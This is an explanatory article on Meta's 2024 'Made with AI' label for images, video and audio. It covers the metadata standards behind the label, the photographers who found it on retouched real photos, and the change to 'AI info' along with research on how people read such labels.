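# Meta's "Made with AI" label and its change to "AI info"

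## What Meta promised in February and April 2024

In May 2024, Meta began adding a "Made with AI" label to images, video and audio on its platforms Facebook, Instagram and Threads. The label was meant to tell people when AI had produced what they were seeing or hearing. Meta changed the wording to "AI info" on 1 July 2024, after photographers complained that the label was appearing on real photos. The label came out of two announcements, in February and April 2024. More than forty countries had elections that year, and Meta later cited the label to a US senator who had asked how the company was keeping a pledge about AI fakes in elections.

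Before 2024, Meta already put the words "Imagined with AI" on photorealistic pictures from its own image generator. It had also introduced a disclosure rule for political advertisements in November 2023, according to NPR's *Meta will start labeling AI-generated images on Instagram and Facebook* (2024), and TikTok and YouTube already required users to disclose realistic AI content. In 2024, Meta promised for the first time to label content from other companies' AI tools in ordinary, unpaid posts.

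### How a file carries its history

To label a picture made elsewhere, Meta needs evidence of its provenance, meaning where the file came from and how someone made or edited it. Much of that evidence is metadata, which is data stored in a file that describes the file but does not appear in the picture, video or sound itself.

The simplest form is a single field, "digital source type", from the IPTC, a press industry standards body. It records how an image was created. IPTC recommends that generators set it to "trainedAlgorithmicMedia" for AI-made images. IPTC's *New Digital Source Type term added* introduced a separate value for composites in which AI has filled in or extended part of an existing image. On its own, the field has no protection against tampering.

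The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) has a more elaborate standard. Users see its records under the name Content Credentials, which MIT Technology Review's *Why Big Tech’s watermarking plans are some welcome good news* (2024) likens to a "nutrition label". As C2PA explains it, the camera, editing software or generator writes a list of statements about the file, including any use of AI. It then adds a cryptographic hash (a short code computed from the content) and signs the whole record with a private key. Software that opens the file later can check the hash and the signature, and a change to either the picture or the record will show up as a mismatch. A successful check proves that the record is intact and belongs to the file, but C2PA states explicitly that it does not prove the picture is truthful. A Content Credential can also include the IPTC value.

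Metadata is easy to remove. An invisible watermark is harder to lose because it is a signal hidden in the image, video or sound itself, which software can read but people cannot see or hear. C2PA uses these watermarks as a backup, to find a record again after it has been separated from its file. If a file has neither metadata nor a watermark, a platform can still ask for self-disclosure, which means the user states when posting that the content was made or altered with AI.

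### Nick Clegg's post of 6 February 2024

Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, announced the plan in a post on the company's site and in an interview with Good Morning America. He said that in the coming months Meta would label AI-generated images on its three platforms, including those made with other companies' generators. The post named Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Adobe, Midjourney and Shutterstock. Meta would recognise their images by industry signals, mainly the "AI generated" entries in C2PA and IPTC metadata. IPTC welcomed the news a day later and noted that Meta's own generator already wrote "trainedAlgorithmicMedia" into its files. Images from Meta's generator also carried a visible mark and an invisible watermark.

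So the plan depended on other companies' work. Clegg promised to label the six companies' images "as they implement their plans" for adding metadata, and OpenAI had only just started. If a generator added no signal to its images, Meta had nothing to detect. IPTC also pointed out that uploading pictures to Facebook and other social platforms was one of the main ways they lost their metadata. If someone downloaded a picture from such a platform and posted it again, it could therefore have no metadata.

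Companies had begun to build signals into image generators, but not yet at the same scale into tools that produce video and audio. Meta therefore said it would add a disclosure tool and require people to use it when they posted photorealistic video or realistic-sounding audio that had been digitally created or altered. Those who did not could face penalties. An Instagram help page published while the label still read "Made with AI" gave examples. People had to disclose a realistic video of people walking around an outdoor market, a song with AI-generated vocals and a reel with a realistic AI voiceover. They did not have to disclose a landscape in cartoon style or a video with only minor resizing and cropping. Images needed no disclosure, although Meta would still label them if it detected a signal.

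These rules could inform the public about what honest users and cooperative companies produced, but they were much weaker against people who meant to deceive. Someone who stripped the metadata from a fake photograph had no duty to disclose that it was fake. Users did have to disclose fake videos, but Meta could not automatically detect when they failed to do so.

Clegg told Good Morning America that the labels would not be a "perfect solution", and his post acknowledged that people can strip out the markers. NPR quoted him as saying that Meta might add "a more prominent label" where altered media created a particularly high risk of deceiving the public on an important matter.

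### The Munich accord and the order of events

Ten days later, on 16 February, technology companies launched the Munich accord at the annual Munich Security Conference (Munich Security Conference, 2024). PBS News' *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* (2024) lists Meta among eight companies whose executives gathered to announce it and reports that twelve more signed on.

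The accord has a narrower subject than Meta's labels. AI Elections Accord's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024) covers only realistic AI-made sound, video or pictures of two kinds: those that misrepresent how candidates, election officials and other key figures in an election look, what they say or what they do, and those that mislead voters about when, where and how to vote. On provenance, the signatories set themselves the goal of attaching signals of origin "where appropriate and technically feasible". The steps beneath that goal are just as guarded:

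- Companies would support the development of tools such as watermarks or signed metadata (the text names C2PA as an example), "with the understanding that all such solutions have limitations".
- They would be "working toward" attaching machine-readable information, "as appropriate", to realistic audio, video and images that users generate with their models.
- Platforms would be "seeking to detect" deceptive election content that people could mistake for real. This "might include" reading open-standard identifiers from AI companies and letting users disclose AI when they upload.
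- They would also seek to address what they detected, for instance by "working to provide contextual information" on realistic AI content.

Nearly every verb in the accord describes an effort, so a company that tried and failed would still have kept its word. The accord excluded research models and products sold mainly to other businesses, and its commitments ran only "through 2024". Senator Mark Warner (2026) asked for new commitments in letters he sent in March 2026, and called such voluntary efforts "imperfect and no substitute for comprehensive federal legislation". The Brennan Center (2024), a US law and policy institute, thought the accord could make a real difference if companies followed through robustly. It considered the accord's greatest weakness to be that the promises were vague and voluntary, with no duty to report progress and no benchmarks by which outsiders could measure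 it.

Clegg's post cannot have been a response to the accord, because nobody had signed it yet, though drafting was presumably under way by early February. The detection measures that the accord suggests, reading other companies' identifiers and asking uploaders to disclose AI-generated content, are the ones Clegg had just announced. Meta therefore signed a list of possible measures that already included its own plan. Only what the company did after 16 February could count as carrying out the accord, and Meta mainly cited another source when it explained its April announcement.

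### The altered Biden video

That source was the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions. Reuters' *Meta oversight* (2024) describes it as "funded by Meta but run independently". Meta must follow the Board's rulings on individual posts and has 60 days to answer its policy recommendations, which are not binding. On 5 February 2024, the day before Clegg's post, the Board published its first ruling on Meta's policy for manipulated media.

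The case concerned a seven-second Facebook clip of President Joe Biden. In the original footage from October 2022, he placed an "I Voted" sticker above his adult granddaughter's chest, where she had told him to put it, and kissed her on the cheek. Someone had looped the moment of contact to make it look like inappropriate touching, and the caption called Biden a paedophile. The post had about 30 views, though other copies of the clip had gone viral. Meta left the post up, and in *Altered Video of President Biden* (2024) a majority of the Oversight Board agreed that the existing rule gave no ground for removal. Some members dissented, holding that a false video that viewers might take as evidence of a serious crime was not protected speech, and that milder measures would not prevent the harm.

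Meta's rule, written in 2020, did not apply to the Biden clip. It banned only videos that AI had created or altered and that made a person appear to say words they had not said. The clip had been edited without AI, and it changed what Biden seemed to do rather than say. The rule did not cover fake audio at all. The Oversight Board called the policy "incoherent", and its co-chair Michael McConnell complained in the Board's press release that the rule "lets other fake content off the hook".

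The Board made three recommendations. Meta should extend the policy to audio, to depictions of people doing things they did not do, and to content altered by any method. It should state which harms the policy was meant to prevent, such as interference with the right to vote. And it should stop removing manipulated media that broke no other rule, and instead label it as significantly altered and possibly misleading. The Board favored labels partly because they restrict speech less than deletion does. It also thought that removals can create distrust and accusations of a cover-up, and that labels could be applied more widely than fact-checks, because fact-checkers' capacity varies by language and country.

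The Board advised Meta not to include photographs in the expanded policy for the time being. Because there are so many photographs, people might assume that everything without a label was trustworthy if Meta labeled only a small portion. Meta had also presented evidence in an earlier case that labels lose their effect over time, possibly because people see too many. The system Clegg described the next day began with still images because those were the files that carried signals.

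### From removal to labels

Meta answered on 5 April 2024, the last of the 60 days it had to respond. Monika Bickert, its vice president of content policy, announced the changes in a post. *Altered Video of President Biden* (2023), a page on the case that Meta kept updating, contains the formal reply. In May, Meta would begin labelling video, audio and images as "Made with AI" when it detected industry signals of AI or when users disclosed its use. In July, it would stop removing content that broke only the manipulated-video rule. The interval was meant to give people time to learn the disclosure process before the removals ended. Meta would still remove posts that broke other rules, such as those against voter interference or harassment, whether a person or an AI had made them. Fact-checkers would continue to rate false or altered content, which Meta then shows lower in the feed.

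In support, Meta cited a policy review begun in spring 2023, consultations with more than 120 stakeholders in 34 countries, and a survey of over 23,000 people in 13 countries. In the survey, 82% favoured warning labels for AI-generated content that shows people saying things they did not say. This is strong support for labelling one kind of deception, but weaker evidence for the neutral notice Meta was about to put on any picture with an AI signal in its file, whether or not the picture could mislead anyone.

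Meta marked all three recommendations as "implementing in full", and the Oversight Board's *Meta Makes Significant Changes to Manipulated Media Policy* welcomed the announcement. "In full" seems generous for the first recommendation, because the Board wanted rules that did not depend on how someone had altered a file, and Meta named its main label after one method. The Biden clip, for example, was made by ordinary looping, so it would have given Meta's new system no AI signal to detect. But the disclosure duty also covered realistic video altered without AI, so the uploader might have had to declare the clip, and Meta would then have labeled it "Made with AI" even though no AI was used.

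### The high-risk label

The more prominent label that Clegg had mentioned in February was the part of the system closest to the Board's request. Meta wrote it into its misinformation rules that month. The Oversight Board's *Alleged Audio Call to Rig Elections in Iraqi Kurdistan*, a ruling published in June 2025, gives the fullest account of the label's design.

Meta can put the high-risk label on images, video or audio that pose a "particularly high risk of materially deceiving the public" about something important, if there are reliable indicators that someone digitally created or altered the content. The label reads, "This content may have been digitally created or altered to seem real." If there are also reliable indicators of AI, Meta can use a firmer version, "This content was digitally created or altered with AI to seem real." Neither version lowers a post's ranking in the feed or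 removes it from recommendations. People who try to reshare a labelled image or video may see a warning first, unless the post is an Instagram story or a Facebook reel.

People have to decide when to apply this label, because no file signal can show whether a post threatens to deceive the public about something important. In the Kurdish case, Meta's staff consulted a news outlet and an outside partner organisation before labelling an audio clip in which two politicians seemed to plan election fraud. They labelled some copies but not others, for fear of marking posts that debunked the recording. The Board held that this contradicted Meta's commitment in the Biden case to label all identical instances. Meta's *Alleged Audio Call to Rig Elections in Iraqi Kurdistan* (2025) reports that the company has since changed its internal guidance to cover identical copies, except those shared to condemn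 or debunk the content.

### The letter to Senator Warner

On 14 May 2024, Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat who then chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to every signatory of the Munich accord. He asked for "the specific measures your company is taking to implement the Tech Accord", then posed nine questions on topics including provenance signals, public education, detection tools and help for victims of impersonation. *Senate Intel Chairman Pushes Companies to Follow Through On Commitments* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2024) includes the letter.

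Meta (2024) replied on 11 June in a letter signed by Kevin Martin, its vice president for North America policy. Meta called itself a proud signatory of the accord and answered the first question, on provenance and labelling, with its measures from February and April: labels based on industry signals or self-disclosure, the high-risk label, and the visible and invisible marks on its own images. That September, in AI Elections Accord's *Progress Update* (2024), Meta also listed the May labels among its work to "align with the goals" of the accord. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025), however, traces the labels to the Board's recommendation and the company's own policy development, and does not mention Munich. The two accounts are compatible. The labels were a fair example of what the accord asked for, and Meta could properly report them as such, but there is little sign that the accord led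 Meta to introduce them.

The letter gives less detail on detection. Warner had asked what internal classifiers (software that judges from the content itself whether AI made it) Meta was developing. Meta referred him to its first answer, which describes no such classifier. Elsewhere it wrote that its approach was "the cutting edge of what we believe is technically possible right now", but conceded that it was not yet possible to identify all AI-generated content and that people could remove or obscure invisible markers. It was working on ways to make watermarks harder to remove, including Stable Signature, which builds the watermark into an image as it is generated.

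Warner published the companies' replies on 7 August. In *Chairman Warner Shares Responses from AI Companies* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2024), he credited many of them with clear policies against misuse but found "a very concerning lack of specificity and resourcing on enforcement". He was writing about the signatories in general, not Meta's labels. The weaknesses Meta had conceded to him all concerned AI content that would go unlabeled. Meta's letter contains nothing about real photographs being wrongly labeled, although "Made with AI" had by then been in use for some weeks.

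## Why real photographs were labelled "Made with AI"

Within weeks of the label's launch, photographers began finding it on pictures they had taken with a camera. In the cases where the cause is known, they had used a generative tool in Adobe Photoshop to make a small repair. Photoshop recorded the use of AI in the file, and Instagram had only one label for all files with such a record.

### From the camera to the label

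The clearest example is in *Instagram Photos Are Being Labeled ‘Made With AI’ When They’re Not*, an article on the photography news site PetaPixel. PetaPixel took an ordinary photograph of a street in Istanbul and used Photoshop's Generative Fill to remove a tiny mark from a wall. Generative Fill replaces a selected area with new pixels from Adobe's image generator, Firefly.

When a user exports a picture edited in this way, Photoshop automatically attaches Content Credentials. Adobe's help page already described this in January 2024, when a user quoted it in *Content Credentials* (2024), a thread on the company's forum. In another thread, *Generative AI and Metadata* (2024), Stephen Marsh posted the metadata of a file saved from the spring 2024 version of Photoshop. The metadata lists the action as "c2pa.edited" and the software as Adobe Firefly. Its IPTC digital source type is "compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia",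 the value for pictures that are only partly AI-made.

PetaPixel then uploaded the Istanbul photograph, and Instagram marked it "Made with AI". PetaPixel also removed the same speck with three older retouching tools: the Spot Healing Brush, Content-Aware Fill and the Clone Stamp. The picture looked the same each time, but Instagram added no label, so the label depended on something in the file other than the visible image. This fitted Meta's February plan to read the AI entries in C2PA and IPTC metadata. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, later confirmed the cause, as reported in TechRadar's *Instagram is tagging real photos as 'Made with AI'*: "It's just the metadata on the image." Metadata is often lost in ordinary handling, so its absence doesn't show how someone made a picture.

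### Which Adobe tools triggered it

In June 2024 PetaPixel extended the test to other Adobe tools. PetaPixel's *This is What Makes Instagram Flag Your Photo as ‘Made With AI’* and the Istanbul test together gave these results:

| Adobe tool | Technology | "Made with AI" label |
|---|---|---|
| Generative Fill | Firefly | Yes |
| Generative Expand (extends a picture beyond its edges) | Firefly | Yes |
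| Generative Remove (then in early access) | Firefly | No |
| Neural Filters, Sky Replacement, AI noise reduction, Super Resolution | Sensei, Adobe's older AI | No |
| Spot Healing Brush, Content-Aware Fill, Clone Stamp | Conventional retouching | No |

The label did not depend on how much a picture had changed. Removing a speck of dust with Generative Fill triggered the same label as turning a dog into a kitten, which PetaPixel did with the same tool. Yet someone could replace the whole sky without triggering the label.

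The label also did not reliably show whether generative AI had been used. PetaPixel found no C2PA record in files edited with Adobe's Generative Remove, although the tool uses the same Firefly technology as Generative Fill. Adobe replied that it would attach Content Credentials once the tool left early access. Generative Fill may not have triggered the label consistently either, since PetaPixel's *Meta is ‘Evaluating’ After Backlash Against Instagram’s ‘Made With AI’ Tags* (2024) mentions users who got no label after using it.

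Meta also labelled fully AI-generated images inconsistently. In PetaPixel's tests, Instagram labelled images from OpenAI's DALL-E, Firefly and Meta's own generator, but missed those from the online version of Stable Diffusion. SmartCompany's *Photographers miffed as Meta slaps ‘Made with AI’ label on edited photos*, however, reports that DALL-E images also went unlabelled. Meta's detection or OpenAI's metadata may have changed between the tests.

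### Created or edited

The standards Meta was reading already distinguished generated images from retouched ones. Alongside "trainedAlgorithmicMedia" for generated images, IPTC had the composite value, which its *Composite with trained algorithmic media* (2023) dates to July 2023, ten months before Meta's label. IPTC's *Digital Source Type* also lists a value, with a creation date of 2022, for changes such as sharpening and noise reduction that leave the main content alone.

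The names were obscure. In September 2024 IPTC revised the composite entry, which now reads "Edited using Generative AI". The entry for generated images reads "Created using Generative AI". C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non-Synthetic Content* (2026) makes the same distinction. In it, the first value covers media augmented, corrected or enhanced with a generative model, and the second covers material made entirely by a model without existing media as its main input.

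Despite this difference, Instagram put the same label on a DALL-E picture and on a photograph with one speck removed. Meta largely acknowledged this problem in June, when a spokesperson quoted by PetaPixel said the company was reviewing its approach "so that our labels reflect the amount of AI used in an image". Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*, a summary of Meta's own account, also reports that content with minor AI edits was getting the label, which surprised many creators.

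Other companies did use the distinction. IPTC reported later in 2024 that Google used both values and marked photographs edited with the Magic Eraser tool on its Pixel phones as AI-edited.

Still, the composite value would have solved only part of Meta's problem, because it does not measure the size of an edit. The user who began the *Generative AI and Metadata* thread asked whether anything in the file could distinguish dust removal from a replaced background, and nothing in the metadata Marsh posted does. C2PA now describes a way to record which regions of a picture AI has modified, but even a precise outline of those regions would not show whether the change matters.

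### What the photographers had done

Some of the photographers who complained had used a generative tool. Peter Yan asked Mosseri on Threads why his picture of Mount Fuji had the label, writing that he had used no generative AI, "only Photoshop to clean up some spots". PetaPixel reports that Yan acknowledged removing a trash bin with a generative tool. Mosseri asked whether the label had appeared automatically, and it was gone by the time the article came out.

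The columnist Dave Lee writes in the Deccan Herald that Matt Suess set out at 3:30 in the morning to photograph the sunrise at Mesa Arch in Utah's Canyonlands National Park. Suess blended several frames to get the exposure right and removed a dust spot with Generative Fill. Instagram and Threads both labelled the result. Suess was open about the edit but objected to the wording. SmartCompany quotes his reply that the photo was "slightly edited with AI — big difference from made with AI".

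Other photographers said they had used no generative tool, and their cases are harder to explain:

- **Eric Paré** makes light paintings, long exposures in which a moving lamp draws shapes in the air. Instagram labelled his pictures from the Uyuni salt flats in Bolivia, and Đuđić Kalinin, in *Instagram is now labeling real photos as “Made with AI”*, reports that he got the same result with three images. Paré published a photo of the back of his camera showing the original shot. He told the writer of PetaPixel's *Instagram’s ‘Made With AI’ Tag is Inaccurate, Misleading, and Needs to Go* that the pictures had gone through an AI program that removes noise, meaning grain.
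- **Monika Rohfeld** had photographed a man on Coney Island. She listed only flash and ordinary adjustments of contrast and brightness. After a commenter mentioned Photoshop's crop tool, she recalled that a tiny sliver in one corner had needed filling, as Đuđić Kalinin recounts.
- **Pete Souza**, a former White House photographer, had posted a scan of an old 35mm film picture of a basketball game. According to heise online's *Meta labels real photos as AI-generated*, he said he had not edited it with AI and suspected a change in Adobe's software. The label later disappeared.

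Rohfeld named Content-Aware Fill, which did not trigger the label in PetaPixel's test. But Photoshop also offered Generative Expand as an option when cropping, and that tool did trigger it. Souza suspected the cropping tool. Both photographers may have used a generative feature without noticing, which was easy to do with old and new tools side by side in the same program. Yan's first denial shows that people can misremember routine retouching. Another possibility is that the AI record stayed in the file after a generative edit was deleted, as the user who started the *Generative AI and Metadata* thread found. A finished photograph could then get the label without containing any AI-made pixels.

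Paré's case fits these explanations less well. PetaPixel and a photojournalist writing for Fstoppers each found that noise reduction in Adobe's software did not lead to a label, but Paré did not name his program, and other companies' software may have written different metadata. In *"Made with AI" label on Instagram*, a thread on the forum of the software maker Topaz Labs, one user reported getting the label after only sharpening a picture, though the report is unverified. Paré's camera photo is good evidence that he captured the scene, but it doesn't show what software later did to the file. The metadata of his files would show where the error lay. The program's maker was at fault if the program recorded noise reduction as generative editing, while Meta was at fault if the program used IPTC's value for minor corrections.

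### Whose fault was it?

Mosseri replied that Instagram was "just respecting the file's mark". He said people were doing "benign things in Photoshop that are technically using AI", and agreed that the result was frustrating. He was right that the label came from a mark in the file, and not from Meta's software misidentifying Suess's sunrise as a fake. But Mosseri paraphrased the mark as "AI was used to make this", whereas the Photoshop record that Marsh posted described an edit to a composite. Meta chose the word "made" and applied it to files with either kind of mark. Its spokesperson, quoted by PetaPixel, said Meta was working with the toolmakers so that its labelling "matches our intent". Better metadata might have helped with Paré's pictures, but Meta could have corrected the wording for Suess's on its own.

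Adobe defended Content Credentials as a record of how a file was made and edited. Andy Parsons, who runs the company's Content Authenticity Initiative, told PetaPixel that platforms should describe an image as made with or generated by AI only when it is "wholly AI generated". For an edited picture, he wanted viewers to have access to the full record. The standard was built to express this distinction, but Adobe still says that platforms decide whether and how to display the metadata.

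Adobe's case has two weaknesses. First, Adobe's own record was incomplete, because Generative Remove left no Content Credentials. Second, reserving the visible label for wholly generated images would exempt some serious fakes, such as a real photograph of a politician with one invented object in his hand. Most people scrolling past would never open the record to find the edit. Adobe also had a commercial reason to want mild treatment for edits, because it was selling generative tools to working photographers. SK321 (2024) complained in *Meta tags images as "Made with AI" if You Use Gen Fill*, a thread on Adobe's forum, that the company had promoted these features as time-savers for the people who now had to explain the label to clients.

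The photographers' complaint was partly about language. "Made with AI" can mean that AI played some part in making a picture or that it produced the whole thing, and only the first was true of Suess's picture. Suess told Lee that a casual viewer would think "the whole thing was a prompt". This was a guess about how others read the label, but it has some support. Claire Leibowicz of Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that develops guidelines for AI companies, drew on case studies from Meta and others in the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Can AI be developed and used responsibly?*. She concluded that people want to know the difference between "AI-edited" and "AI-generated", and that many do not care about cosmetic changes.

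The label may have damaged photographers' reputations, but this is poorly documented. SK321 feared that clients would think the photographs were generated, and stopped using AI tools on pictures meant for the web. Photographers such as Paré, whose real images already look unreal, were most at risk from a label that cast doubt on them. But the complaints describe fears and annoyance rather than lost commissions, and SmartCompany notes that Meta's algorithms did not penalise posts for carrying the label.

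A commenter at Fstoppers argued that people who use AI tools should accept the tag or do the work by hand, and a contributor to the *Generative AI and Metadata* thread thought that anyone who wanted to hide their use of Generative Fill probably should not be using it. This is a fair reply to someone who objects to any disclosure, but it does not address the complaint of Suess, who disclosed his edit and wanted a more accurate description. Nor does it resolve the inconsistency that a photographer could make the same repair with the Clone Stamp and have nothing to disclose.

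Lee sided with Suess but thought Meta had a reason to be heavy-handed, because in an election year annoying photographers was a lesser evil than letting fake pictures through. This argument has some merit. By reading the composite value as well as the one for generated images, Meta could catch a real photograph that someone had seriously altered with Generative Fill. But it could have used a more accurate label. One Instagram user quoted by TechRadar proposed separate tags, "edited with AI" and "made with AI". That would have described Suess's sunrise correctly, though his dust spot edit would still have had the same tag as PetaPixel's kitten. TJ Thomson, a lecturer in visual communication at RMIT University in Australia, told SmartCompany that he wanted labels to show which parts of an image someone had edited, or how. He said viewers would still have to judge whether an edit was innocent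 or meant to mislead.

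## The change to "AI info" and the 2024 elections

Meta changed the label twice in 2024. On 1 July it replaced "Made with AI" with the less definite "AI info" on every labelled post, whether the content was generated or only edited with AI. On 12 September it began to distinguish between the two, announcing that posts only edited with AI would no longer show the label in plain view.

### New words on the same files

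Meta had found that people took "Made with AI" to mean more than it intended. The Decoder's *Meta responds to criticism, changes 'Made with AI' label to 'AI info'* reports that the company hoped the new name would make clear that AI had not necessarily created an entire labelled image. People could tap the label for more information, but Richard Lawler's *Instagram’s ‘Made with AI’ label swapped out for ‘AI info’* in The Verge reports that they saw the same message as before.

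Meta also continued to use C2PA and IPTC metadata to trigger the label. Matt Suess had used Photoshop's Generative Fill to remove a dust spot from a sunrise photo, so the photo would still have been labeled in July, but the new label no longer implied that AI had made it.

The new wording was fairer to Suess and corrected the label for retouched photographs, but it made the label vaguer for everything else. "AI info" applies equally well to a retouched photograph and to an image that DALL-E produced from a prompt, which "Made with AI" had described accurately.

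### Edits move to the menu

In September Meta said it wanted the labels to "better reflect the extent of AI used". If a file's signals showed only AI editing, Meta would move the label from beneath the user's name to a menu in the corner of the post. Content that Meta detected as AI-generated would keep the visible label, and Meta would show whether the label came from an industry signal or from self-disclosure. Meta could already have distinguished AI-edited from AI-generated content in May, using IPTC's separate values for the two.

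The two changes would have affected Suess's photograph and a DALL-E image as follows, provided that the metadata survived and Meta read it correctly:

| Period in 2024 | Suess's sunrise, one dust spot removed | Image made entirely with DALL-E |
|---|---|---|
| May and June | "Made with AI" on the post | "Made with AI" on the post |
| From 1 July | "AI info" on the post | "AI info" on the post |
| After the September change | Nothing on the post itself; AI information in the menu | "AI info" on the post, with the reason for the label |

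This is close to what Adobe's Andy Parsons had asked for in June. The menu may not show viewers much of an edit's history, however. Meta promised on a help page in early 2026 that viewers could learn from the menu how AI had modified a post. But Photoshop's metadata did not distinguish removing a speck from replacing a background, at least in the 2024 example on Adobe's forum.

The menu rule applies to edits that Meta detects from signals. According to the same help page, people who declare an AI edit themselves use the "AI info" label. A user who declares an edit could therefore get a more conspicuous label than one who does not.

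### How Meta understood its mistake

Meta explained the change in a case study for Partnership on AI, whose guidelines on synthetic media it supports. Partnership on AI (2024) released the study on 19 November, with case studies from Microsoft, the media-authentication company Truepic and others. According to Meta, the problem was that the "Made with AI" label was applied to small edits but suggested greater use of AI. Meta said "AI info" was meant to cover content either made or edited with AI.

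Partnership on AI's *Towards Responsible AI Content* quotes Meta's prediction in the case study that AI will soon play a meaningful part in much, or even most, online content. If that is right, a label that shows only that AI was used will end up on most posts and give viewers very little information. Partnership on AI recommended that companies work out which uses of AI are "material", meaning they affect what the content conveys. Its examples of material uses include content about elections and pictures of people doing things they did not do. Colour correction and noise reduction are usually immaterial, but colour correction could be material if someone used it to change a politician's skin colour.

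*Watermarking and Metadata for GenAI Transparency at Scale* (Hilbert, Greene and colleagues, 2025), a workshop paper on Meta's experience, similarly attributes the changes to Meta's struggle to meet users' expectations about which edits were material and what words to use. It also lists problems that new wording could not fix, such as fragile metadata and imperfect watermarks.

The September rule, however, sorts content by whether AI generated or edited it, which is only a rough substitute for materiality. A generated picture of a dragon gets a visible label, while a news photograph with a weapon added by AI may have only a menu entry. Data Phoenix, an AI newsletter, noted that Meta was making the label less prominent for edited content even though such edits vary widely. People may mistake a seriously altered photograph for an untouched one because they see no label on it.

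Meta justified the change by arguing that the display should match the amount of AI involved. There is some evidence that this works for ordinary posts. Partnership on AI's *10 Things You Should Know About Disclosing AI Content* reports one organisation's finding that most AI-edited content on a social media platform had only cosmetic or artistic changes. Another platform said that many creators did not know they had made AI edits that would trigger a label. Partnership on AI names neither company. If Meta's platforms are similar, the September rule spares many harmless photographs but fails on a small number of edits, including those most worth labelling.

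For those, Meta still had the high-risk label and its fact-checkers. EU DisinfoLab (2024), a nonprofit that studies disinformation, explains that content fact-checkers rated false or altered would also get an overlay with more information. Both measures depend on a person noticing the image first, which a visible "AI info" label might have helped with.

When Meta moved the label in September, the people most likely to lose a visible label were those who had left the metadata in place. The move made less difference to anyone determined to deceive, because they could already avoid the label. The Verge reported in June that Instagram had stopped labelling PetaPixel's retouched test picture once PetaPixel copied and pasted it into another Photoshop document.

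### How often people opened the label

The new wording had drawn a different complaint in July, when Digital Camera World's *Meta updates its "Made with AI" labels after backlash* objected that "AI info" did not distinguish removing dust from making a significant edit. The photographer Noah Kalina had written that if the old label covered retouched photos, the term "effectively has no meaning", and the new label covered just as much. Meta responded that people could tap the label for context.

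Meta later published figures on how often people interacted with the "AI info" label from 1 to 29 October 2024. It counted a label view whenever the app displayed the label, and a label action when someone did something with it, such as clicking to learn more. The last column below is approximate because it is calculated from Meta's rounded totals.

| Platform | Labelled items with label views | Label views | Label actions | Actions per 100,000 views |
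|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | over 360 million | over 380 billion | over 26 million | 7 |
| Instagram | over 330 million | over 1 trillion | over 60 million | 6 |
| Threads | over 730,000 | over 150 million | over 480,000 | 320 |

Meta called this "notable user engagement". The totals are large, but people on Facebook and Instagram acted on the label about once in every 15,000 times it appeared. On Facebook, people acted on the label on fewer than 2% of labelled items. Because people so rarely open the explanation, it cannot make up for vague wording on the post itself.

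The low rate does not prove that people ignored the label. Many views must have lasted only a moment as someone scrolled past, and a person who took "AI info" to mean that AI was involved had no need to tap it. The number of people who opened a label is also unknown, because Meta counted actions, and one person could account for several.

The count covers organic content, although a small part of the labelled content on Facebook had a temporary paid boost. It omits items whose labels nobody saw, and Meta warns that the count may miss labels on some content edited with AI. Meta gave no total for all posts, so the figures, including the 360 million items on Facebook, do not show what share of its content had a label. They also do not separate labels based on detected signals from those based on self-disclosure, or show how many labels were wrong or how much AI content had no label.

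### What experiments found about wording

If hardly anyone opens the label, its effect depends largely on how people understand the visible words. Before Meta chose either name, Ziv Epstein, David Rand and two colleagues had compared nine possible terms. Eastwood describes the study in *How should AI-generated content be labeled?*, written for MIT's business school. The researchers surveyed more than 5,100 people in the United States, Mexico, Brazil, India and China. They randomly assigned each participant one term and asked which of 20 described types of content it applied to.

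People associated "AI generated", "generated with an AI tool" and "AI manipulated" most closely with content made using AI. They associated "deepfake" and "manipulated" most closely with misleading content, whether or not AI was used to make it. "Edited" did not fit either category well. Adding "AI" to "manipulated" greatly changed what people thought the term covered. Chinese speakers took "artificial" to suggest human involvement, while speakers of the other languages took it to suggest automation.

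"AI info" was not among the nine terms. The results suggest that the letters "AI" alone would make people think about how a post was made rather than whether it was misleading. They don't show whether people would take the label to mean that a photo was retouched or fully generated, because "info" doesn't specify what AI did.

In experiments with news headlines, participants trusted headlines less when they were labeled "AI-generated", even when the headlines were true. The Decoder reports that in a second experiment, the distrust disappeared when researchers told participants the label meant that AI had only improved the clarity and style of the text, but it remained when they gave no definition. Participants who got no definition seem to have assumed that AI had written everything. If people make the same assumption about pictures, "AI info" may have misled them about Suess's photograph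 almost as much as "Made with AI" did, and the September change would have helped him more than the July one. This is uncertain, because the experiments used text and a more explicit label.

In October and December 2023, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues showed 7,579 Americans a social media post with an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as misleading (*Labeling AI-generated media online*, 2025). Some participants saw no label, and others saw one of several labels below the image. They then rated how likely they were to share or otherwise engage with the post and, after a distracting task, how much they believed its claims.

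In the first experiment, the "AI-Generated" label had a small effect, lowering belief by 0.14 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the answers spread). A label calling the image altered, manipulated or fabricated lowered belief by 0.27. In the second experiment, a label stating both that AI had generated the image and that it could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34. The "AI-Generated" label did not significantly affect people's stated willingness to share the post in either experiment, but the other three labels in the first experiment all reduced it.

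The research predates "AI info", but that label is less explicit than "AI-Generated", so there is little reason to expect it to do more to stop people believing or sharing fakes. Meta's high-risk label, which warns that someone created or altered the content "to seem real", is closer to the combined label that did best on belief. If "AI info" was only meant to tell people how a post was made, it could succeed without changing what they share. Wittenberg and colleagues make this point, and participants found the "AI-Generated" label more helpful for understanding how an image was made than labels about its truth.

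Conditions on a real feed are probably less favourable. Each participant saw only one post, and some still said they had missed the label at first glance. All the images were misleading, so the experiments did not test how a label affects an honest photograph. The researchers also warn that labelling only some AI content could make the rest seem more trustworthy, though they acknowledge that the evidence is mixed. The September change made that risk more relevant, because some posts with a known AI signal now looked like posts with none.

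### What the election accounts show about labels

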